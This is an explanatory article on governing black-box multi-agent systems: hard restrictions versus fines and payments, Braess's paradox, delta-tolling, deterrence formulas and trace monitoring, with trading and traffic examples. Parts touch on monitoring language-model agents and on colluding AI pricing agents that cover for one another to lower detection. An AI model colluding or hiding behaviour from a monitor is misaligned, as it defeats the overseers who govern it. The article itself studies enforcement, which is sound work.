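# Self-learning governance of black-box multi-agent systems: enforcing norms on agents whose internals cannot be inspected

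## The problem of governing agents that cannot be inspected

In self-learning governance, an operator sets rules for many independently built programs acting at once in a shared system, watches what they do, and revises the rules as it learns how they respond. The approach comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies several decision-makers sharing one environment. It deals with cases where the operator cannot look inside the programs it governs.

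*Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a stock market on which high-frequency trading programs place most of the orders. Each program trades for its owner's profit, and together they can produce high volatility and sudden crashes. The exchange and its regulator want stable prices, but it would be difficult for them to inspect the strategies and ban the dangerous ones. The strategies belong to the traders, and an exchange that demanded to see them would probably lose business. Oesterle and colleagues require the regulator to prevent crashes while leaving investors free to profit from their own intricate strategies.

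### Basic terms

An *agent* is a program or person that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A trading program that reads the outstanding bids and offers and decides to buy 200 shares is an agent, and so is a human trader who does the same by hand. The difference hardly matters for governance. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) requires only that an agent can act and that its actions influence the environment, whatever its physical nature. A *black-box agent* is an agent whose goals, code and reasoning cannot be inspected by the governor, who knows only its actions and their effects. The trading program may be a black box to the exchange even though the bank that wrote it can inspect it.

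The *governor* is the body, human or software, that sets and enforces norms for a population of agents. On the trading platform, it is the exchange. The *system objective* is the governor's goal for the whole system, for instance that no share price moves by more than 5 per cent in a minute. It may differ from the agents' own goals, since a trader can profit from a sharp price move.

A *norm* is a standard for what agents must, may or must not do. Suppose the exchange adopts the norm that no program may send more than 100 orders a second. It can impose this as a *hard restriction* (also called "regimentation"), which makes the forbidden action impossible. The exchange's computers then discard the 101st order. Or it can impose a *sanctioned norm*, which an agent can break but is penalized for breaking if the governor detects the violation. The 101st order then goes through, and the program's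 owner pays a fine if the exchange notices. The program can weigh that fine against the profit from the extra order. Usage varies, and Oesterle and colleagues reserve "norm" for standards that agents can violate and call the unbreakable kind "rules".

The exchange needs records to detect violations. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states and actions of one agent or one run, such as a day of one program's orders and cancellations and the prices at the time. A *monitor* is the component that classifies observed behavior as compliant or in violation; here, it is the software that counts orders in each second. The *degree of restriction* is the share of an agent's possible actions that the governor forbids at a given moment. If a program can choose among ten kinds of order and the exchange blocks four of them during a sharp fall, the degree of restriction is 0.4. The exchange can set its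 limits once, in advance (*fixed governance*), or revise them during operation in response to what the traders do (*adaptive governance*).

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. When prices start to fall, each program that normally offers to buy shares can keep its offers open or withdraw them. If all the others have withdrawn, a program that stays will buy shares that keep losing value, so it withdraws too. Universal withdrawal is therefore an equilibrium, but it is also the crash that the exchange hoped to avoid. Oesterle builds his thesis on the observation that self-interested agents often settle into a stable pattern that need not be good for the system, or even for the agents themselves.

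### What the governor can and cannot see

An exchange has no general right to its members' source code, and members have good reason to refuse it, because a strategy loses its value once competitors can copy or anticipate it. A law or licence condition could force members to disclose their code, but disclosure would not be enough for the many agents that now run on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Such a network stores what it has learned as a huge set of numbers, and even its makers cannot reliably read a goal or plan from them. A regulator that obtained the network could run it on test cases, but would still only be observing its behaviour.

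In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues define software institutions on the assumption that an institution has no advance knowledge of which agents will join or when they will leave. They also assume that it has no knowledge of the agents' individual goals, that it has no control over how they decide, and that their compliance is not guaranteed.

The governor can see the agents' actions, which on the exchange are orders and cancellations. It can also see the public state of the system, meaning current prices and outstanding offers, and outcomes such as the trades that follow and the price an hour later. It cannot see the goals, plans and reasons behind an order, and it cannot simply infer them from what it sees. *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (Pernpeintner, 2021) explains that a strategic agent's action may express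 what it wants, but may also anticipate a competitor's move, concede to a stronger opponent, or serve to mislead. For example, a program that places a large sell order and cancels it a second later may have reacted to news or tried to frighten other traders into selling, and the trace can be identical in both cases. An exchange can therefore enforce a limit on cancellations far more easily than a ban on bluffing, and much of the design of norms for black-box agents consists of replacing standards about intent with standards about observable actions.

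A governor that sees only actions and outcomes can still learn from them, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. At each time step *t* the learner observes a state *s*ₜ, chooses an action *a*ₜ and receives a number *r*ₜ, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and often chance. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time by making actions more likely when good results have followed them. The learner must balance trying new actions (exploration) against repeating those that have worked (exploitation). A trading program might receive its profit as reward. A governor might receive 1 for every minute in which prices stay within bounds and 0 otherwise, and its actions would be decisions about which orders to allow.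 Learning often takes thousands or millions of simulated runs, according to Oesterle, and a live market cannot supply that many trials. When the traders also learn, the governor's environment keeps changing, so the mathematical guarantees that hold for a single learner in a stable environment no longer apply.

### From social laws to learning governors

The earliest work in this line assumed that agents would obey the rules. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers mobile robots in a shared building, each programmed by a different person. Having one person program all the robots would be impractical, particularly as robots come and go. Without common rules, the robots would have to negotiate at every near-collision or overload a central controller with requests. The paper proposes a middle option called a social law, a constraint that the designer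 fixes in advance and every programmer follows, such as keeping to the right of the path. Each programmer gives up some plans but can rely on how the other robots will behave.

How much a law restricts agents' freedom depends on its design. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed this with robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid. Their first traffic law sends every robot round a single loop that passes through every node. No two robots collide, and each reaches its target in a number of steps that grows with *n*². On a 20-by-20 grid the loop has 400 nodes, so a robot whose target is one node behind it needs 399 moves to get there. Their second law is for robots that can sense neighbours one node away. Robots travel along a network of one-way streets and give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, which lets them follow paths close to the best available. They also proved that finding a useful law automatically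 is, in general, NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

All of this fails if a programmer cheats. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, imagined a warehouse where the law requires robots to return each tool to its storage place. A new designer, under pressure from his bosses, builds a robot that saves time by leaving tools lying about. They modeled the incentive to do this as a two-player game. If both agents follow the law, each gets 2. An agent that breaks it against a law-abiding partner gets 10 and leaves the partner with −10. If both break it, each gets −5. Breaking the law gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does (10 against 2, or −5 against −10), so the only equilibrium is for both to break it.

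Their remedy was to include some reliable agents that retaliate against offenders, so that an offender who meets one gets −5 at best. If enough agents retaliate and everyone knows it, breaking the law no longer pays. This assumes that newcomers weigh their expected payoffs and know about the threat, but a governor of black-box agents can verify neither. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that the theory of social laws had neglected stability, and that obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field, and relaxing it as an urgent problem.

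Electronic institutions, software environments that control what passes between agents, dropped the assumption. The idea goes back to Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis on computerised auctions. These institutions were designed for open systems, which Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) define as systems whose participants are unknown in advance, come from different developers and act to maximise their own utility. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a working version, in which each outside agent talks only to a personal mediator inside the institution (called a "governor", in a narrower sense of the word). Owners can build their agents however they like, provided the agents can open a communication channel. The mediator passes each message to a manager program, which checks it against the rules of the current activity and either forwards it or refuses it.

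The example is a very simple trading platform where buyers and sellers both name prices. A buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The manager finds the bid invalid, the mediator reports the failure to BIGWire, and the bid never reaches the market. Blocking the bid doesn't require knowing why BIGWire sent it. AMELI also records an obligation to pay when a buyer accepts an offer, and deletes it once the buyer has paid.

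Early electronic institutions fixed their rules before any agents joined. Because adaptive agents can search for weak points in fixed rules, researchers began to let norms change while the system runs. For example, the autonomic electronic institutions of the mid-2000s adjusted their own norms using methods such as genetic algorithms. Most of this work concerned norms that agents could break.

At the University of Mannheim, Michael Pernpeintner, who later published as Michael Oesterle, applied the idea to hard restrictions. His 2021 governor counted what agents did in each state and removed actions until the expected harm fell below a threshold. The 2022 paper made the governor a reinforcement learner that decides at every step which actions each agent may take. It did better than either no control or total control at the larger sizes of a simulated coordination game. The 2024 thesis combined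 this work and added other learning methods.

Oesterle and colleagues preferred restrictions to fines because a fine works only on an agent that minds paying it, and a uniform fine works evenly only if all agents mind it to a similar degree. Nobody can check either condition on a black box. Their own method, as they acknowledge, requires the governor to control the channel through which agents act. An exchange has this control because every order passes through its computers. Oesterle and colleagues assume that agents obey the restrictions, so the 2022 experiment does not test what happens when an agent finds a way around the channel.

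### One owner, many owners, and the open internet

Whether a governor controls the channel depends largely on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under common rules, and each governs its own agents and depends on the framework for the rest. The trading platform is an example. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and each side has to distrust the other until it can verify something. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about the Web, where agents from different developers cross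 social contexts and jurisdictions and no one can control them all centrally.

The black-box problem is mildest when one owner controls all the agents and can at least read their code and logs, though a learned network is still hard to interpret. When the agents have many owners, the problem is normal.

This matters more in 2026 than it did when the Mannheim work began because of *language-model agents*, in which a large language model makes the decisions. Software around the model lets it plan, act through digital tools, observe the result and repeat. Such agents are cheap to deploy and can take a far wider range of actions than a trading program. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' personal agents have begun to appear as "users" of services that companies built for human customers. They also explain that rules designed for people work poorly for agents because agents act faster than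 a human supervisor can intervene, many copies of one agent share the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent whose identity lasts an hour.

The same report gives some reason not to overstate the scale of the problem. Consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups showed that, in mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. The report describes this as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. The main reasons to work on the problem now are the direction of deployment and the consumer agents that are already arriving without any company having planned for them.

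### The steps of the job

For an exchange or any other governor, the work has a natural order. The governor first chooses its means of influence: it can forbid an action, fine it, or pay agents to do something else. It then has to watch behaviour, usually seeing only part of it, and infer from incomplete records whether an agent complied. It can use those records to improve its norms, for example by learning through trial and error which actions to forbid, or by deriving written norms and suitable penalties from past behaviour. It should also test whether enforcement works on the agents it will actually face, which are increasingly language-model agents. Once the norms are in force, it must decide when new evidence justifies a change, given that traders need rules they can plan around. Only after all this can it judge what outside enforcement has achieved and what it would still have to ask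 of the agents' owners.

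## Choosing between forbidding, fining and paying

An exchange that wants no program to send more than 100 orders a second can discard the 101st order, fine the owner for sending it, or pay owners a rebate for each day their programs stay within the limit. All three methods might keep the market equally calm, but they differ in what the exchange must control and know before it starts, and for many governors that difference determines the choice.

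### What each means requires

Forbidding an action requires control over the channel through which agents act. The exchange has that control, but a city that closes a road has much less, since a driver can go round the barrier and then somebody has to stop the car. Oesterle points out that theoretical models mostly assume obedience. A real governor needs a procedure for agents that disobey, and he thinks it must end in physical force if all else fails. However, a governor can forbid an action without knowing the agents' motives.

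Fining works only on agents that change their behaviour in response to penalties. People usually do, but a program does so only if the penalty affects whatever part of it makes the decisions. A bank's trading program will learn to avoid fines if the bank trains it on profit after fines. But if the bank's legal department pays the fines from a separate account, the program will carry on as before until somebody at the bank rewrites it.

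*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several forms that a fine can take for AI agents. A learning agent can lose reward. A language-model agent can lose points on a score used to allocate valuable transactions, or lose access to the network. The paper also describes a simulation of competing platforms whose pricing agents learned by trial and error. When researchers added a penalty to the learning rule for any price above the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. The agents could not overlook the penalty because it was part of the rule by which they learned. A governor of black-box agents cannot build a penalty into their learning rule, but it can bill the owner or withhold business and then see whether anything changes.

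Paying agents to comply requires a budget. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) counts rewards for compliance as a kind of sanction. For an agent, losing a rebate of 200 is as bad as paying a fine of 200, but the governor's costs are very different. Suppose the exchange has 500 members, each of whom could make 200 a day by exceeding the limit. To buy their compliance, it must pay each member at least 200 a day, including those who would have complied anyway, for a total of at least 100,000 a day. A fine that deters everybody costs only the monitoring. Paying fast programs to slow down also gives owners a reason to build fast programs just to collect the payment.

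Payment has the advantage of needing no authority over the agent. A website that can neither block nor fine a stranger's agent can still offer it a discount for following a protocol.

Oesterle also sketches a way to change incentives without money, by limiting a resource. In his example, a city closes some of its parking spaces. Drivers can still make any trip, but some trips become less attractive, and the drivers' total welfare can rise. But the governor can't calculate the effect beforehand unless it knows how a shortage changes what each agent wants to do.

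### The disagreement between Mannheim and Utrecht

Oesterle's first objection to fines and payments is that nobody can check whether a penalty matters equally to all black-box agents, whereas removing an action makes it unavailable to every agent. The governor could set a separate fine for each agent, but it would then have to tell the agents apart, know which penalties matter to each, and justify different fines for the same offence. With fines or payments, the governor also needs the means to keep increasing them until behaviour changes, and agents that anticipate its policy may find ways to exploit it.

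In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues around Utrecht University argue against forbidding. They consider it particularly difficult in open systems and argue that it restricts the agents' autonomy unnecessarily, even when it achieves the objective.

That autonomy can be useful. Suppose a trading program has sent 300 mistaken orders and tries to cancel them all at once. If the limit of 100 a second covers cancellations too, a hard restriction keeps some of the orders in the market for another two seconds. If exceeding the limit leads to a fine instead, the owner can decide that cancelling them all immediately is worth the money. Yan and colleagues allow for such cases in a programming language for norms. One of their sample rules fines an agent for missing a deadline unless the agent was in an emergency.

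Some experimental evidence suggests that violations can be useful. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) simulated cars on a two-lane ring road, where the governor wanted short trips and few halted cars. In one scenario, three-quarters of the drivers were cautious and the speed limit was 3 metres a second, or about 11 km/h. The researchers tried all 256 ways of assigning one of four fines to each of four traffic situations. Only ten met their target, and all ten relied on some drivers speeding. With light traffic and an obstacle on the road, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9 and 17 per cent. But 11 km/h is a very low limit. When the researchers raised it to 8 metres a second, every driver obeyed it in that situation under the best settings. Useful violations may therefore be a sign that the norm is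 wrong. A governor that is new to its agents will often have wrong norms, so it has reason to start with fines and forbid only what it is sure should be forbidden.

The Utrecht position is weak where the Mannheim one is strongest, because it requires the governor to know something about agents' preferences. The ring-road study assumes that the governor knows what each type of driver would pay to speed, and that drivers' budgets and the governor's fines are in the same unit. The journal version, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz's *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, requires only an estimate of these preferences. It suggests that agents might declare them on entry or that the governor might learn them from behaviour. Learning from behaviour is more plausible in a competitive market, because a trader who knows that the exchange will base the fine on a declaration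 will declare a low figure.

A governor can stop a behaviour entirely even if agents respond differently to fines, as long as the fine is more than any of them would pay. Unequal responses become a serious problem when the governor wants some agents to do a thing and others not to, as when it manages traffic on a road. Forbidding an option is difficult too, because the governor has to foresee what agents will do once it is gone.

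### When removing an option helps

Two small games in Oesterle's thesis show how differently a ban can turn out. Two agents each choose *a*, *b* or *c* at the same time. Both games treat the two agents alike, so the tables need only one number per cell: the payoff to an agent that plays the row's action while its partner plays the column's. A pair such as (*b*, *c*) names the two agents' choices. (With only two actions, a ban would leave the agents no choice at all, so three is the smallest number of interest.)

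| Game 1 | Partner plays *a* | Partner plays *b* | Partner plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays *b* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays *c* | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the first game, each agent gets 2 at (*b*, *b*) and 1 at (*c*, *c*). But an agent whose partner plays *b* can get 3 by switching to *c*, so (*b*, *b*) does not last. At (*c*, *c*), an agent that switches to *a* or *b* gets 0, so both agents stay there, with a total payoff of 2. If the governor forbids *c* to both agents, *b* gives a higher payoff than *a* whatever the partner does, so both play *b* and the total rises to 4. Forbidding *a* instead would have no effect, because neither agent was playing it.

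| Game 2 | Partner plays *a* | Partner plays *b* | Partner plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays *a* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays *b* | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent plays *c* | 0 | 6 | 4 |

In the second game, (*c*, *c*) is an equilibrium with a total of 8. The highest possible total is 9, when one agent plays *b* and the other plays *c*. If a governor forbade *c* in the hope of raising the total, the best remaining equilibrium would be (*b*, *b*), and the total would fall from 8 to 4.

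Under the payoffs Oesterle prints, the second game has another equilibrium besides (*c*, *c*), which he treats as the only one. If both agents play *a*, each gets 1, and an agent that switches alone gets 0, so (*a*, *a*) is also an equilibrium, with a total of only 2. The fall from 8 to 4 therefore assumes that the agents settle on the better equilibrium both before and after the ban. One ban also helps, contrary to Oesterle's conclusion that none can. If the governor forbids *a*, then *c* becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, and the agents are certain to end up at 8.

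This matters because a governor can't choose which equilibrium its agents settle into, so Oesterle judges a restriction by the worst equilibrium it leaves. He also narrows the search by proving that a ban can improve the worst equilibrium only if it removes an action that agents use there. If every action in that equilibrium remains available, no agent gains a new reason to leave it, because a ban adds no options. In the second game the worst equilibrium uses only *a*, so banning *a* can help but banning *c* alone can't.

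No ban that applies equally to both agents can achieve the total of 9, because *b* and *c* must both remain available, and then both agents choose *c*. The governor could assign *b* to one agent and *c* to the other, but this would give one of them 3 and the other 6, and leave neither any choice. Oesterle considers equal treatment important enough that he avoids such solutions in most of his work. For instance, Oesterle and Sharon searched only for restrictions that were identical for all players.

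All these calculations use the payoffs, which a governor of black-box agents doesn't have. It can try a ban and see where the agents settle, but it may not learn why they settled there.

### Braess's paradox

A ban can benefit everyone, and the classic example is traffic. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, an extra road can make every journey slower, in which case closing it makes every journey faster.

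In Oesterle's version, closing one road cuts the travel time from 17 to 15. Road times from an appendix to his thesis give the same figures for two drivers travelling from a start to a destination. One route goes through junction 1 and the other through junction 2. A short link leads from junction 1 to junction 2.

- The roads from the start to junction 1 and from junction 2 to the destination get congested. Each takes 4 minutes for every car on it.
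- The roads from the start to junction 2 and from junction 1 to the destination always take 11 minutes.
- The link takes 1 minute.

Suppose first that the link is open and the drivers use different outer routes. Each needs 4 + 11 = 15 minutes. Either driver can save time by taking the link, which joins the two congestible roads. That driver has one congestible road alone (4 minutes) and shares the other (8 minutes), so the trip takes 4 + 1 + 8 = 13. The driver still on an outer route now shares a congestible road and needs 8 + 11 = 19. That driver does best to take the link too, and both then need 8 + 1 + 8 = 17. Neither can improve on this alone, because going back to an outer route would take 19.

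If the city closes the link, one driver goes each way and both arrive after 15 minutes. Nobody has to persuade them to cooperate, and all the city needs to know about their preferences is that they want to arrive soon.

*RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reviews results showing that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish route choice makes journeys at most a third longer than under the best possible arrangement. Closures can therefore save at most a quarter of the travel time on such networks. When times rise more steeply, there is no such limit. The paradox is also fairly common in theory. On large random networks, it occurs with high probability at some volume of traffic, though it is less likely at a randomly chosen volume.

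Finding the right road to close is the harder problem. Tim Roughgarden proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result better than *n*/2 times the optimum on a network with *n* junctions. For a network of 59 junctions, that is a factor of nearly 30. Many networks will be easier than this worst case, but a city should not expect to identify the best closure just by looking at a map. The best closure can also change with demand.

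### Closing a road or charging for it

A city can also deal with congestion by charging for it. Oesterle and colleagues compared closures with *delta-tolling*, a scheme that Guni Sharon and colleagues introduced in 2017. It sets the toll on each road from the delay on that road. The comparison uses a standard formula for travel time,

*l*(*f*) = *a* + *b*(*f*/*c*)^*d*,

where *f* is the number of cars on the road, *c* its capacity, *a* the time on an empty road, and *b* and *d* describe how quickly congestion builds up. At each step *t* the toll on the road is

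*τ*ₜ = *R* · *d* · (*l*(*f*) − *l*(0)) + (1 − *R*) · *τ*ₜ₋₁.

The bracket *l*(*f*) − *l*(0) is the delay, meaning the actual travel time minus the time on an empty road. *R* lies between 0 and 1 and controls how fast the toll reacts. The delay is multiplied by *d* so that each driver pays for the delay he or she causes to others. One more car slows each of the *f* cars on the road by the slope of *l*, which adds *f* · *l*′(*f*) to their total travel time, and for this formula that product equals *d* · (*l*(*f*) − *l*(0)).

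In the small network above, a congestible road takes 4 minutes per car, so *d* = 1 and the toll settles at 4 when one car is on it. For a driver who considers one unit of toll as bad as one minute, the outer route totals 19 (15 minutes plus a toll of 4) and the shortcut totals 21 (13 minutes plus two tolls of 4). The driver therefore stays on the outer route, just as if the link were closed. The link always takes one minute, so the formula never puts a toll on it, and the scheme has to discourage its use by tolling the roads at either end.

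Now suppose one of the two drivers doesn't mind tolls at all. He takes the shortcut because it takes him 13 minutes and the outer route would take 15. The other driver, who does mind tolls, has to share a congested road with him whichever outer route she picks, so her trip takes 19 minutes. The average travel time is 16 minutes, which is better than 17, but the first driver has paid for a faster trip that slows the other down.

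Oesterle and colleagues measured this effect by giving each simulated driver a *value of money*, the number of time steps a unit of toll is worth to that driver. They drew it at random from 0, 1, 2 and 5. A driver with a value of 0 ignores tolls, while a driver with a value of 5, who in real life is more likely to be poor, takes long detours to avoid them.

Their first test used a random network of 59 junctions where they knew that closing one particular road would help. Over ten runs, closing that road and charging tolls each cut the average travel time by about 3 per cent. To see who benefited, they fitted a straight line to travel time against drivers' value of money. The slope was close to zero on the open network without tolls and with the closure. Under tolls it was 0.74, so a driver with a value of 5 travelled about 3.7 steps longer than one with a value of 0, on journeys that averaged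 roughly 17 steps. Two further random networks in Oesterle's thesis gave slopes of 0.52 and 0.51.

The second test used a family of networks built by stacking Braess's network on itself up to 20 times. Closures beat tolls by a few percentage points. Tolls again affected drivers unequally. The drivers who minded tolls most had longer journeys on small networks, while those who minded them least had longer journeys on large ones. A city introducing tolls might therefore not know in advance which drivers it would disadvantage.

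Oesterle and colleagues then added the tolls that drivers had paid to their travel times, and tolling did much worse than it had on travel time alone. They describe the tolls as an additional reward that the governor has to invest, which is odd because the city receives this money. If the city returned the revenue in equal shares, the tolls would cost the drivers as a group nothing. Counting the tolls is fair from the viewpoint of drivers who never get the money back. A governor that pays agents to behave well does spend money, so those payments should count fully against that method.

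Two features of the comparison favoured closures. First, the researchers knew beforehand which roads to close, whereas delta-tolling needs only current travel times and could start on an unfamiliar network. Second, all drivers in each run shared a start and a destination, and differed only in how they valued money. Closing a road affects rich and poor drivers equally in this setup, so a slope near zero is expected. In a real city, people who live beside the closed road would bear most of the burden, and a measure based on the value of money would not capture this. The experiments do show that a uniform price can affect drivers very unequally, which is the core of the Mannheim argument.

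### How large a fine must be

A governor that decides to fine has to set the amount. Suppose a program gains *g* by breaking a norm, the governor detects the violation with probability *p*, and the fine is *S*. If the owner keeps the gain even when caught, breaking the norm brings *g* − *pS* on average. An owner who cares only about the average has no reason to break it once

*pS* ≥ *g*, or *S* ≥ *g*/*p*.

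If the owner gains 200 from a violation and the detection probability is 0.25, the fine must be at least 800. At exactly 800 the owner is indifferent between violating and complying, so a cautious governor sets the fine slightly higher.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a scheme in which firms in a supply chain stake a deposit on the honesty of their reports, distinguishes this case from one in which detection also reverses the gain. The violator then keeps *g* only if it escapes detection, and the condition becomes *S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, taking back the 200 lowers the minimum fine from 800 to 600. An exchange can use the lower figure if it can cancel the trades that resulted from the violation, but it should plan for the higher one if it isn't sure.

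The gain and the probability of detection, *p*, must refer to the same period. If an agent gains 200 per day and the chance of detection is 0.25 per month, with 20 trading days in the month, the monthly gain is 4,000 and the fine must reach 16,000. A governor that overlooked this would set a fine of 800, and violations would continue. *p* depends on how much of the agents' behaviour the monitor can observe and how often it checks.

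Monitors also make mistakes in the other direction. Let *f* now be the probability that the governor fines an agent that has complied. Compliance then costs *fS* on average, and a violation brings *g* − *pS*. Complying is at least as good when −*fS* ≥ *g* − *pS*, which rearranges to

(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*.

A fine deters violations only through the difference between the two probabilities, because an agent that is equally likely to be fined whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. With *f* = 0.05, the condition in the example becomes 0.20 × *S* ≥ 200, so the fine must be at least 1,000. At a fine of 1,000, a violator's expected payoff is 200 − 250 = −50, the same as a compliant agent's.

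Every honest member of the exchange loses an average of 50 a day to false alarms, and a member who earns less than that from trading will leave. If the monitor gets worse and *f* rises to 0.20, the fine has to be 4,000 and the honest member's expected loss is 800 a day. Once *f* reaches *p*, no fine works. A governor with a poor monitor therefore does better to improve the monitor than to raise the fine. If it can't, forbidding looks attractive again, provided that the governor can recognise the action when an agent attempts it.

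The amount a governor can collect is usually limited. An agent created this morning with a deposit of 500 cannot lose more than 500, however large the stated fine. If there are no false alarms, the exchange would need a detection probability of at least 200/500 = 0.4 to deter the agent from a violation that gains it 200. The exchange can demand a larger deposit, which keeps out small traders, or watch new members more closely than old ones.

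Agents may also act together. If four agents share a single gain of 200 and each faces its own fine, *ECO/CPO-DAG* gives a lower minimum fine for each, *g*/(*kp*) with *k* = 4, or 200 in the example. But cooperating agents may also cover for one another, and if this lowers the detection probability to 0.05, each fine has to be 1,000.

These formulas assume one-off decisions and owners who consider only average outcomes. A smaller penalty is enough to deter owners who dislike risk or expect to deal with the exchange again. A larger one is needed when a violation brings advantages beyond the immediate transaction. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies sanctions based on the same comparison of gain and expected penalty to language-model agents in a simulated market.

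The formulas also treat breaking the norm as a yes-or-no decision, while an agent can break it by a little or a lot. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a model of price-fixing cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine on its own does not change the cartel's long-run price. Damages that grow with the harm lower the price, and so does a higher chance of detection. A fixed fine may persuade firms not to form a cartel, but it does not rise if an existing cartel charges more. Similarly, if the fine for exceeding the order limit is 1,000 whatever the excess, it gives a program that is going to send 101 orders no reason not to send 10,000. A fine for each excess order would avoid this.

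The same arithmetic applies to rebates. If the exchange withholds a rebate only when it detects a violation, and the detection probability is 0.25, the rebate must be 800 a day for each member, four times the gain it is meant to offset. For 500 members that is 400,000 a day. Poor detection therefore raises the exchange's daily spending under a rebate, whereas under a fine it raises only the stated penalty.

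### Agents with different limits

So far every agent has had the same gain. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) give an example of a mixed population in which 60 per cent of the agents would pay up to 2 to break a norm, 30 per cent would pay up to 3, and 10 per cent would pay nothing. The monitor is perfect, so violators always pay the fine. As the fine rises, the share of agents with a reason to violate falls in steps.

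The paper is inconsistent about whether an agent complies when the fine exactly equals the most it is willing to pay. Under the paper's definition of preferences, an agent willing to pay up to 1 violates a norm with a fine of 1. But in discussing the mixed population, the paper states that a fine equal to the highest limit makes every agent comply. The two readings give different figures for fines of 0, 2 and 3.

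| Fine | Share with a reason to violate, if agents violate when fine = limit | Share with a reason to violate, if agents comply when fine = limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The rest of the paper follows the first reading. The algorithm can try fines up to one unit above the highest limit, which would be pointless if a fine equal to the limit were enough. In the simulations, full compliance requires a fine of 3 when the richest drivers will pay 2. A governor can avoid the question by setting its fine clearly above the limit it is targeting.

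The steps make it hard to find a good fine by cautious experiment. On either reading, raising the fine from 0.5 to 1.5 changes nothing, and a governor that stopped there might conclude that its agents don't respond to fines. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 cuts the potential violators from 90 to 30 per cent. In a large population with many different limits, the number of potential violators would fall gradually as the fine rose, but copies of the same program are likely to share a limit.

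When detection is imperfect, the drops come at higher fines. If the governor catches a quarter of violations, agents compare their limit with a quarter of the fine, so the drops come at fines of 8 and 12 instead of 2 and 3. With the false alarms from the earlier example, they come at 10 and 15.

The percentages are upper bounds on actual violations, because a driver on the ring road who has reason to speed may be stuck behind a slow car. A governor that sees few violations therefore can't conclude that its fine is working, since slow traffic may be preventing them.

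A fine can deter some agents while leaving others free to violate the norm. In the ring-road simulation, three driver types, "BraveRich", "BraveMiddleClass" and "BravePoor", all want to drive fast, but the highest fines they will accept are 2, 1 and 0. At a fine of 2, only the rich drivers still speed. That is acceptable for some norms, for instance when a violation does modest harm and the fine covers it. If a single violation could set off a market crash, the exchange has to price out every agent, and it may not know how high the last agent's limit is. Discarding the order is safer in that case, and the exchange has the channel to do it.

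## Watching behaviour when only part of it can be seen

A fine of 800 deters a violation worth 200 only if the governor detects at least a quarter of violations. An exchange that counts orders on its own computers can detect every violation. A road authority or an online marketplace sees much less, and has to work out what it can prove from its records and how much to spend on further investigation.

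### Norms that a monitor can decide

Dell'Anna and colleagues write prohibitions in three parts: a condition that switches the prohibition on, a state that it forbids, and a deadline that switches it off. In their example, a car that enters kilometre 2 of a highway may not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7. A trace violates the prohibition if the forbidden state occurs when the condition holds or later, but before the deadline arrives.

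Suppose that sensors record each car's highest speed, in km/h, in every kilometre.

| Kilometre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 95 | 68 | 70 | 64 | 69 | 66 | 88 | 110 |
| Car B | 80 | 65 | 69 | 74 | 68 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

Car A complies because it drives at 70, which is not above the limit of 70, while the prohibition applies. It drives at 95 only before the prohibition starts and at 88 only once the deadline has arrived. Car B violates the norm in kilometre 4, although it is slower than Car A in every other kilometre.

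A monitor can check this by reading the trace once. It turns a switch on when the condition holds, turns it off when the deadline holds, and reports a violation if the speed exceeds 70 while the switch is on. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the trace. The definition does not count violations, so one kilometre at 74 and five at 130 give the same result. A governor that sets proportionate fines must also keep a tally.

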